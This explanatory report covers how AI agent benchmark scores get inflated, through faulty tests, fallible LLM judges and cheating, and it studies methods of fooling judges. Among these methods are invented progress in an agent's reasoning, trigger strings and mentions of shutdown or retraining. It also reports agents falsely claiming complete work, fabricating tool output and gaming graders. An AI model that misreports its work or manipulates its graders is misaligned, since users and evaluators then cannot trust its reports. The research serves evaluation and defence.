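# Inflated success rates in AI agent evaluation and their effect on reported progress

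## How is an agent's success rate produced, and what can make it too high?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. Developers and outside testers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and usually report a success rate, the share of runs that a grader passes. Many older AI benchmarks, such as multiple-choice exams, could be marked by a program with an answer key. Agents leave behind edited files, changed databases and free text, which are much harder to mark, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues argue in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Graders therefore make mistakes, including false passes, which are runs that count as successes although the agent did not do the task or broke its rules to do it. Enough false passes will push a success rate above the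 agent's real performance. People use success rates to choose products, assess risks and track how fast AI is improving, so grading errors can affect those judgments too.

### From a task to a published number

In one task from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade agents, a user asks for a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March to 2 April 2025, with breakfast and dinner. In the run that the study reproduces, the agent clicks 31 March as the check-in date instead of 30 March. The run failed because a traveller who relied on that booking would have no room on the first night.

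An agent needs a harness, the software that gives it the task and the tools, runs it and passes the result to the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, notes that an agent's score measures the model and the harness working together. Some testers deliberately vary the harness. The engineering benchmark *PLE* (2026) tests 14 models, most of them in seven different harnesses, runs every task three times in each harness and reports the mean.

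While the agent works, the harness records a trajectory. *Gaming the Judge* represents a run of K steps as a sequence of triples (o, c, a), one per step, where o is what the agent observed (such as a screenshot), c is the reasoning it wrote, and a is the action it took. In one step of the Beppu run, the agent wrote that it needed to select 30 March but clicked 31 March, and the triple for that step records both.

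The grader then reduces all of this to a pass or a fail. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation* (Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents BookingArena, a benchmark of 120 booking tasks on 20 live websites, and splits each request into constraints such as place, start date and end date. One score is the share of constraints that the agent met. The success rate counts a run only if the agent met all of them. If the Beppu request has five constraints (place, check-in, check-out, breakfast, dinner) and only the check-in date is wrong, the run scores 80% on the first measure and zero on the second. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, and *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, also have all-or-nothing scores. Under such a rule, a grader that misses one wrong digit in a date can count a failed run as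 a success.

Evaluators then average the agent's results across websites. BookingArena has six tasks on each of 20 websites, so one false pass adds about 17 percentage points to an agent's rate on that site but less than one point to its overall average. OpenAI's browser agent Operator, in a version from March 2025, scored 83.3% on Orbitz and zero on Booking.com, but only its overall score of 33.0% is likely to appear in a headline.

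In the final step, publication, a share of passed runs becomes a claim about what an agent can do. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it introduced the benchmark table on its launch page as a comparison of the models' "capabilities". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. The table released with it covered fourteen benchmarks. According to Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026), Anthropic made all the measurements itself and described the method in a separate document, the system card, and seven rows had no figure for at least one rival model. Conventions for reporting such details are new. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) invited comments on a draft set of practices until March 2026, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark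 Evaluations* described consistent practice as "only beginning to emerge".

### Tests, state checks, judges and people

Software tasks often come with tests, which are programs that run the agent's code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug reports from Python projects, accepts a repair if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. A state check instead inspects the environment after the run. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. If the Beppu run had taken place on a copy of a booking site, a few lines of code could have looked up the reservation, compared the check-in date with 30 March and failed the run.

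That check needs access to the database and a correct answer fixed in advance, and a tester normally has neither on a live travel site. One task in *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on browser agents, asks for a room at the Legoland Hotel in California through Orbitz on given dates, or for a statement that no room is available. The correct outcome depends on whether the hotel has a room available at the time. Two LLM judges graded that run together. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the record of a run, sometimes with screenshots, and returns a verdict. *SaaS-Bench* uses judges to assess the quality of work that has no single correct form, such as a report. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) notes that exact matches and yes-or-no state checks often cannot handle the variety of agents' output, and that model graders let organisations run thousands of tests without waiting for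 human reviewers.

Benchmarks differ widely in how much of the score depends on a judge. In *ShellBench*, a judge grades 90 of the 100 tasks and code tests grade the other ten. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, model-based grading accounts for 11.53% of the score. Some benchmarks combine a judge with other evidence or checks. In *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of consumer tasks, the judge receives the agent's final message and a list of what changed in the simulated service's database. For its web errands, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) uses a judge only after every programmed check has passed, so the judge cannot pass a run that failed a check.

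Whether a judge catches an agent's mistake also depends on what the judge sees. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs. The judge of the WebVoyager benchmark reads screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the full list of actions. The later WebJudge reads the full list of actions and some of the screenshots but not the final answer. The judge in *Odysseys* (2026) sees all the actions and screenshots and decides on each requirement separately. BookingArena's judge sees only the last screenshot and the web address. The mistaken click on 31 March is recorded in the list of actions, which neither WebVoyager's judge nor BookingArena's sees in full. WebVoyager's judge would have to read the wrong date in a screenshot, and BookingArena's could catch it only if the last page or its address showed the dates.

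Testers calibrate the other graders against human reviewers, who are slow and expensive and sometimes disagree. Rosset and colleagues cite a set of 1,302 web runs on which expert labellers agreed 89.3% of the time. Reviewers disagree partly because "done" needs a definition. Rosset and colleagues count a task as done if "a reasonable user" would consider it done, and they assume that this user would accept $5.95 rounded to $6 but not an extra warranty that nobody asked for. A "true" success rate therefore depends on a stated standard, usually careful human review, although the Beppu booking is not a borderline case under any such standard.

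### Counting a grader's mistakes

Suppose a booking agent makes 100 runs, and careful reviewers find that 40 succeeded and 60 failed. An automatic grader marks the same runs.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent did the task | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Agent did not do the task | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The 12 runs in the second row that the grader passed are false passes. The four good runs that it failed are false fails. Three rates describe the grader:

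- The false positive rate is the share of truly failed runs that the grader passes: 12 of 60, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of truly successful runs that it passes: 36 of 40, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded: 36 of 48, or 75%.

The published success rate would be 48%, although the true rate is 40%. The 12 false passes raise the published rate by 12 points and the four false fails lower it by four, leaving it eight points too high.

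The score comes out too low when a judge wrongly fails more runs than it wrongly passes. *StructAgent* (2026) checked its judge against human labels on 150 web runs and found 7 false passes and 14 false fails. Its verdicts matched the human labels in 86% of runs, and it understated the success rate by 4.7 points. The paper also gives a false positive figure of 4.7%, which is the 7 false passes divided by all 150 runs. The false positive rate defined above divides by the failed runs only and would be higher, so false positive figures from different papers are not always comparable.

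A grader's false positive rate can vary with the tasks it grades. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge that reads screenshots passed 15.4% of failed runs on phone tasks (the AndroidWorld benchmark) and 27.9% on desktop tasks (OSWorld).

The way testers combine repeated attempts can increase the effect of grading errors. Some report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent can never do the task, and the grader wrongly passes 20% of failures, with each error independent of the others. The agent scores 20% with one attempt and 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, with three, since a single false pass is enough. If the tester requires all three attempts to pass, the score is under 1%.

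### How a failed run gets a pass

Sometimes the judge is wrong or is misled. In the Beppu case, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first failed the run because the date was wrong. It passed the run after the researchers rewrote the agent's reasoning to state that the system had confirmed the correct date, even though every click and screenshot was unchanged. Judges also make mistakes without such tampering. Rosset and colleagues describe a dilemma over how many screenshots to give the judge. With too many, the relevant ones are hard to find, and the last few alone may not include the step that went wrong.

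In other cases a test or state check is faulty. A check that looks for a Beppu reservation under the user's name but doesn't compare the dates will pass the 31 March booking every time. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, had a real fault of this sort. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should recognise this and decline. Zhu and colleagues found that a trivial program that returned empty responses got credit on those tasks and reached a 38% success rate on the airline portion. They trace such faults to violations of two conditions: an agent should be able to succeed only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should pass a run only if the agent succeeded.

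The remaining cause is cheating that the grader does not detect. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI publication by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, so that the result no longer measures the skill. It separates solution contamination, where the agent gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, where the agent exploits a weakness in the scoring. For example, a booking agent on a simulated website could cheat by writing the reservation directly into the system through an internal interface. The reservation would exist and the date might be right, but a real travel site is unlikely to leave such an interface open. *LifeVal* runs a second grader to look for such cheating and sets the score to zero when it finds any.

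Faulty checks and cheating overlap, since an agent can game a grader only if its check is weak. A faulty check can also pass an ordinary mistake, so to identify cheating, an auditor has to look in the agent's trajectory for a shortcut around the work.

None of these causes requires intent to deceive. In the Beppu run, the agent identified the right date in its original reasoning but clicked the wrong one. On cheating, NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, holds that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

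### Level, trend and ranking

A success rate that is too high at one date has an inflated level, but this doesn't always mean that progress is overstated. Suppose that an agent's true rate rises from 40% to 60% in a year. If the published figures are 48% and 68%, the level is eight points too high at both dates, but the reported gain of 20 points is correct. If the published figures are 48% and 75%, the trend is inflated too, because the reported gain is seven points too large. If the published figures are 48% and 62%, the level is still too high at both dates, but the reported gain is six points too small. The grader in the table above would produce this last pair if its error rates stayed the same, because a better agent has fewer failed runs that the grader could pass by mistake.

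Changes to an evaluation can also distort a trend, even when the model stays the same. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found faults in the evaluation, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. Anthropic reports that the same model scored 95% after repairs and with a less restrictive harness. A chart that used the old setup for last year's model and the new one for this year's would show a large gain, much of it due to the change in setup.

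The ranking is wrong when errors favour some agents over others. On τ-bench, the empty-response program scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Anthropic's guide gives a subtler example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The instructions in several of METR's tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grading required agents to exceed it, so models that ignored the instructions scored better than models that followed them.

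When an evaluation compares an old model with its successor, an error in the ranking is also an error in the trend. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how an Anthropic employee named Buleandra saw a newer model improve enough that the result seemed worth reporting to the company's researchers. The transcripts showed that the model habitually added LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database returns, to its queries. This harmless habit happened to help the model avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

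## Can an agent's own account of its work make a judge pass a failed run?

An agent's own account can make a judge pass a failed run, at least with the judges tested so far. In the Beppu example, false statements in the agent's reasoning turned a fail into a pass although every click stayed the same. *Gaming the Judge* reports the same effect across a large set of failed runs, but its size depended on the judge. After the researchers inserted claims of progress that never happened, GPT-4o passed more than half of the failed runs, while o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, passed about one in seven. Because researchers arranged for the misleading words in these experiments, published scores are too high for this reason only if agents also mislead judges without being told to.

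### A confident agent and a plain one

The first experiment in *Gaming the Judge* used two browser agents, both built on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The researchers told one agent to report problems plainly, such as a page not loading, and the other to use confident language and treat any trouble as minor. Both agents attempted 50 booking, shopping and navigation tasks, and their true success rates were nearly identical.

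Two judges then graded the runs from the actions, screenshots and reasoning. For the confident agent, the success rate was 19.6 percentage points too high when GLM-4.1V judged the runs and 22.9 points too high when GPT-4o did. On 50 tasks, that is about 10 or 11 undeserved passes.

Confidence probably does not explain the whole gap. In the paper's larger dataset, GPT-4o passed 29% of failed runs even when it saw the agent's original reasoning, so it would probably have overrated the plain agent too. The instruction to sound confident may also have changed what the agent did, not just how it described its actions. A second experiment therefore kept the agent's behaviour fixed.

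### Rewriting the reasoning and nothing else

The second experiment used 800 recorded runs on 659 web tasks. Of these, 300 came from AgentRewardBench, an existing collection with its own success labels, and agents built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-405B produced the other 500. Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote the agent's reasoning at each step, using only what the agent could have known at that point. The actions and screenshots stayed the same, so a failed run was still a failure, and if a judge changed its verdict to a pass, the new wording was the likely cause.

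The rewriting took five forms. Two changed only the style, making the agent sound more competent or more careful. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming imaginary faults in the website, or reinterpreting the task so that whatever the agent had done seemed to satisfy it.

The results are easy to misread because the paper reports increases both in percentage points and relative to the starting rate. GPT-4o passed 29.2% of failed runs with the original reasoning and about 56.5% with invented progress, a rise of 27.3 percentage points, or 93.8% of the starting rate. The abstract's statement that manipulation can inflate false positive rates "by up to 90%" is a relative figure. Relative figures can make a good judge look fragile. When the rewritten reasoning blamed the website, o4-mini's false positive rate rose by 117%, but this was only 7.5 points, from 6.4% to about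 14%.

False claims of progress had the largest effect, adding 20 to 30 points to the false positive rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. A more competent tone typically added 5 to 10 points, and a more careful tone had comparatively little effect.

The differences between judges were just as large. The table shows the rise under invented progress, in percentage points, for four of the nine judges. The last column gives the rise when the judge's instructions warned against trusting the agent's reasoning blindly.

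| Judge | False positive rate, original reasoning | Rise with invented progress | Rise with invented progress and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9% | 36 | 32 |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary runs did not predict how much an agent's false claims of progress would affect it. GLM-4.1V and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same F1 score (0.857 and 0.855), which combines precision and recall, but false claims raised GLM-4.1V's false positive rate by at least 20 points and Claude's by 7.5. A tester who chooses a judge by its F1 score could easily pick the one that such claims mislead more.

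One possible explanation is that these models read screenshots badly and rely on the text instead. To test this, the researchers replaced each screenshot with a written caption. Invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots. Poor vision may account for some of the effect, but most of it remained with captions.

### Why the judges changed their verdicts

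The researchers also read cases in which a judge correctly failed a run at first but later passed it, and they found four recurring mistakes. In the simplest, as in the Beppu run, the judge believed the agent's explanation without checking it against the recorded actions.

In other cases the judge overlooked what the user had asked for. One task was to find cruises through the Suez Canal in April and May 2025 and list their durations. The agent clicked through pages about French Polynesia, Croatia and the Great Lakes, then stopped and reported finding nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the run, noting that the agent could have looked for a general list of cruises. When the reasoning was rewritten to describe the same clicks as a systematic search that had ruled out every possibility, Gemini passed the run on the grounds that the agent had established that the website had no such cruises.

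Judges also counted effort as completion. In one run, a user asked for the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in Mission Bay, San Francisco, in 2021. The agent found a sale for $1.08 billion, recognised that the property was an office complex, and ended by asking whether it should keep looking. Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, passed the run after the rewriting made the agent sound more competent, even though the agent never gave an apartment price.

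The judge's fourth mistake was to accept an excuse. In one run, the agent could not identify a hotel and submitted a contact form instead. The judge received rewritten reasoning about login problems and website limitations, and it treated the form as a satisfactory result.

### Remedies and their cost in recall

Warning the judge is the easiest remedy, and the table above shows that it worked best for the judges that needed it least. It removed more than half of the rise for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, a third for GPT-4o and about a tenth for Pixtral-12B. The researchers also tried a rubric adapted from WebJudge, in which the judge first lists the key points a successful run must satisfy. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did.

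Extra computation helped less than it appears from the paper's figures. In one version, the judge graded each run several times and the majority verdict counted. When the agent's account included invented progress, the paper reports that GPT-4o's false positive rate rose by nearly 93% with four votes and about 84% with 32. These must be relative increases, because a rate that starts at 29% cannot rise by 93 percentage points. The first is close to the 93.8% reported for a single verdict. If the starting rate stayed at 29.2%, using 32 votes instead of four reduced the rise from about 27 percentage points to about 25.

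The other figures for extra computation also make sense only as relative increases. When the rewriting changed only the tone, GPT-4o's increase fell from about 23% to 15%, or from roughly 7 points to 4. The researchers also raised Claude Sonnet 4's limit for reasoning before its verdict from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (pieces of words). With invented progress, its increase fell from about 36% to 22%, or from roughly 6 points to 3 at the 15.6% starting rate in the table. Voting can't do much about a false claim that the judge accepts nearly every time, because it works by canceling random errors.

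A tester could also hide the reasoning from the judge, which prevents the agent from using it to manipulate the verdict but also removes information that an honest agent provides. An action log may show only that the agent clicked on element 147, while the reasoning explains that this button started the search. When o4-mini judged runs without the reasoning, its precision hardly improved and its recall fell by more than 13 points, so it marked many more successful runs as failures.

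Hiding the reasoning or adding a strong warning cut the share of flipped verdicts by up to 30% to 40%, but also lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. The judges with the lowest false positive rates under manipulation also had the lowest recall. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these remedies mostly make a judge stricter, without making it better at telling real progress from invented progress.

### Trigger strings and talk of consequences

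Retraining the judge might avoid the trade-off. The evidence comes from a much cruder way of fooling a judge, described by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They discovered it when a training run went wrong. A model that was supposed to learn to solve problems began producing only short opening phrases, and the LLM judge that supplied its rewards kept marking them as correct.

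Zhao and colleagues then gave ten nearly empty answers, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, to a range of judges. Each judge also had the question and a reference answer. Across five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted these non-answers 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Rates varied widely between question sets. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% on a set of general questions but 28.2% on problems from a mathematics competition.

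As a remedy, the researchers kept only the first sentence of 20,000 worked solutions, labelled them all as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A small judge trained on this mixture accepted the non-answers 0.1% of the time. It agreed with human graders on ordinary answers as closely as GPT-4o did, so greater resistance need not make a judge worse at its normal work. But a single punctuation mark is much easier to recognise as a non-answer than a plausible false report of a hotel booking, and *Gaming the Judge* did not test any retrained judges.

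Voting was again unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues combined step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over five verdicts, the average for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the average for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Telling a judge about the consequences of its scores can also change its verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. They then repeated the test with one sentence added to the instructions, which said either that low scores would lead to the model's retraining, that they would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges labelled the same number of responses unsafe as before, or fewer.

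The largest shift came from DeepSeek-R1 on subtly harmful responses, where the promise of release lowered the share it labelled unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3%. The paper's abstract mentions this drop alongside the threats of retraining and shutdown, but those threats lowered the three judges' figures on the same responses by 2.3 to 7.1 points. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so a tester reading it would not have noticed their influence.

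These judges assessed the safety of short texts, and nobody knows whether the effect is as large when a judge grades an agent's run. Testers can also easily avoid the effect by leaving the consequences out of the judge's instructions, but they have less control over what an agent writes.

### From a misled judge to an inflated score

The data in *Gaming the Judge* allow an estimate of how much a misled judge would change a success rate. The paper's precision, recall and false positive rates imply that 440 of the 800 runs succeeded, a true success rate of 55%. GPT-4o's verdicts on the runs with their original reasoning would give a rate of 63.5%. If every failed run contained invented progress, and the verdicts on successful runs stayed the same, the rate would be about 76%.

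By contrast, o4-mini wrongly failed so many successful runs that its verdicts would give a success rate of 47%, eight points below the true rate. If every failed run included invented progress, the figure would be about 50%, which is still too low. Manipulation raises the score in both cases, but the score is too high only if false passes, including those that would have occurred without manipulation, outnumber false fails.

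These are also worst-case figures, because another model was instructed to invent progress and add it to every failed run. Ordinary agents presumably make such claims less often and less skilfully. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the more resistant ones, such as o4-mini and gpt-5-mini, were better at checking claims against screenshots. The best judges of late 2026 will probably do better still, but the experiment doesn't show that.

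The success labels are another weakness. GPT-5 labelled the 500 new runs, and it agreed with one human annotator on all 50 tasks the researchers checked. But the scores of two other models on the same sample imply that only two or four of those 50 runs were successes. GPT-5 must have labelled at least 140 of the 500 runs as successes, even if all 300 runs from AgentRewardBench were successes too. The sample was therefore unrepresentative and provides very little evidence of how well GPT-5 recognises a successful run. If GPT-5 wrongly labelled some successes as failures, the judges' false positive rates are overstated, but the flipped verdicts would still show that wording alone can change a grade.

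Finally, the study covered only web tasks, and its judges were given the agent's reasoning at every step. Many graders get less of the agent's account. For example, it can reach WebVoyager's judge only through the final answer. A check of a booking database doesn't use it at all.

### What agents report when nobody tells them to mislead

Agents sometimes misreport their work without being told to. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures this with OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files. In one task it audits the security of a billing service, and in another it turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief. The files all fit in the model's context window, so the agent can read every one. The agent is also asked to explain how it decided what to cover.

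The researchers tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 1,140 runs. They used the record of each run to work out which files the agent had opened, leniently counting a file as opened if the record contained a single distinctive line from it. An LLM judge then compared the agent's report with the list of files it had not opened. The researchers also planted defects in the files and checked which ones the agent reported.

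| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a misleading report, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in another 65.9%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

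In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to helper agents. The models were then more likely to open every file. When they still missed some, 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model, omitted this.

These rates do not describe agents' work in general. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Studies of ordinary use give lower figures, which depend on what counts as a misleading report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked only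 for severe cases and found that agents misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert.

Some false reports start when a tool fails without returning a clear error. In the experiments of *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents made up a value the tool had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases. Agents that received a clear error message reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence to the instructions to give agents a way to report failure made dishonest responses about a tenth as common. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) also points to weak error signals, along with training that favours answers that look helpful and complete. On this explanation, an agent can mislead its user without intending to deceive.

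Training on a judge's verdicts could make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. During training, it began to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has similarly attributed the o3 model's false claims about its own actions to training graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model to report failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench.

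But persuasive language does not work on every judge. Yang and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a fixed persuasive response that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, came closer to testing whether a misleading report would make a judge pass a run, which OverclaimBench did not test. The paper used customer-service runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where a state check grades each run. In 36% of 1,730 failed runs, the agent told the customer that it had completed an action when it had not. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

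Advani gave five LLM judges a sample of runs and measured how well they could tell these false claims from real successes. No judge achieved an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, even with the full specification of the task. Runs in which the agent used words of completion received scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded. This suggests that the judges were relying on the agent's account. They also had trouble recognising failed runs without that account. AUROC still did not exceed 0.65 when Advani removed the closing message, or when Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the user's requests and the tools' output.

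## How often do LLM judges pass failed runs in ordinary use?

On unaltered runs, LLM judges have passed anywhere from almost none to 60% of failures. Judges from 2024 and 2025 had the highest rates. Several judges from 2026 pass fewer than one failed run in ten, but they also wrongly fail roughly a sixth to a third of successful runs, so their scores are often too low. All but one of the studies behind these figures compare judges with human labels, and the human labelers sometimes disagree with each other.

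### Twelve judges in 2025

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve LLM judges against human labels for 1,302 agent runs. The runs covered 351 tasks from five web benchmarks and used four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning and labelled each run a success or a failure.

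The most precise judge, GPT-4o reading a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it passed were failures. The paper mistakenly describes this as 30% of all runs. The false positive rate was much lower because most runs in the collection failed. Rosset and colleagues count 356 human-labelled successes among the 1,302 runs. Together with the judge's precision and its recall of 83.1%, this count implies that the judge passed about 14% of failed runs and failed 17% of successful ones. It would have reported a success rate of about 33%, compared with 27% from the human labels.

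This judge's precision varied widely between benchmarks. It was 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in office software, but 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images. On WebArena, the judge gave the agent built on Qwen2.5-VL a success rate of 52.6%, compared with 33.3% from the experts. It therefore ranked that agent above the GPT-4o agent, while the experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher. On WorkArena++, a harder version of WorkArena, the judge understated the success rates of two of the four agents.

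Agents in these runs were not told to mislead anyone, but some of the judges' mistakes resemble those in *Gaming the Judge*. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped, and the judge wrote that it had purchased them. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and said it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

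The benchmarks' official rules, which are programmed checks, produced fewer false passes but many more false fails, with 83.8% precision and only 55.9% recall. One rule rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name.

The human labels are also uncertain. The 89.3% agreement between experts comes only from the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, which a second person also labelled. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues later re-examined 30 runs from the collection that the original annotators had labelled as successes, and rejected eight. In one, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. If the original labels were too generous, the judges' precision was even lower than 70%. Some of the eight rejections may reflect a different standard, though, because the expert applied Rosset and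 colleagues' own guidelines.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement with human labels can make a poor judge look good, so many studies also report Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The grader from the first section, which marked 100 booking runs with 12 false passes and four false fails, agreed with the reviewers on 84 runs. The reviewers passed 40% of the runs and the grader 48%. If both had passed runs at random at those rates, they would have agreed on a pass in 19.2% of runs (0.40 × 0.48) and on a fail in 31.2% (0.60 × 0.52), or 50.4% in total. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.68.

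Raw agreement is most misleading when nearly all runs have the same label. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and read images, has a separate judge for the simulated user. That judge agreed with a human on 77% of 100 runs, but its kappa was only 0.14. The human had passed 90 of the runs, so a judge that passed everything would have reached 90% agreement without detecting any failures.

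Kappa treats false passes and false fails alike, so readers still need both error rates. *MM-ToolSandBox* uses Claude Sonnet to grade its agents because Sonnet passed only two of the 56 runs that at least two of three annotators had failed. Another candidate judge passed ten of them. The paper acknowledges that this choice understates the agents' success.

### A judge that looks for evidence on each requirement

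Rosset and colleagues built a judge, the Universal Verifier, mainly to reduce false passes. It first writes a rubric, a list of separately scored requirements, from the task alone. An earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in one step and tended to set requirements that the agent had already met.

The verifier then rates each screenshot's relevance to each requirement and examines the most relevant ones for each. This keeps the number of screenshots manageable without discarding the early part of a long run. The verifier scores the requirements once from the agent's text and actions and again with the screenshots, which take precedence when they contradict the agent. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the page on its screen showed 2.8%. The verifier also checks for side effects, such as an item in the shopping cart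 that the user did not request.

At the end, the verifier gives a process score for the quality of the agent's work and a separate verdict on the outcome. An agent that hits a login wall and reports it can earn full process credit, but the outcome is still a failure because the user did not get what they wanted. One typical run with 47 screenshots required 65 calls to a language model.

Better rubrics accounted for roughly half of the improvement in kappa during development, partly by preventing false fails. For a task to find a concert and songs by its performers, an early rubric required ticket details and web links that the user hadn't requested. A run that failed under this rubric passed under the improved one.

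Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, their collection of runs by Fara-7B, a small browser agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled 106 others, on tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. The table compares outcome verdicts, with the in-house figure first in each cell and the Browserbase figure second.

| Judge and its model | Kappa | Failed runs passed | Successful runs failed |
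|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

Running the older judges on GPT-5.2 mostly made them stricter. On the in-house runs, WebVoyager's judge passed far fewer failed runs but wrongly failed 44% of the successful ones, up from 24%. WebJudge wrongly failed so many successful runs that its kappa fell. A likely reason is that neither design gives the model the whole record of a run, so a careful model may fail a successful run because it cannot confirm the result.

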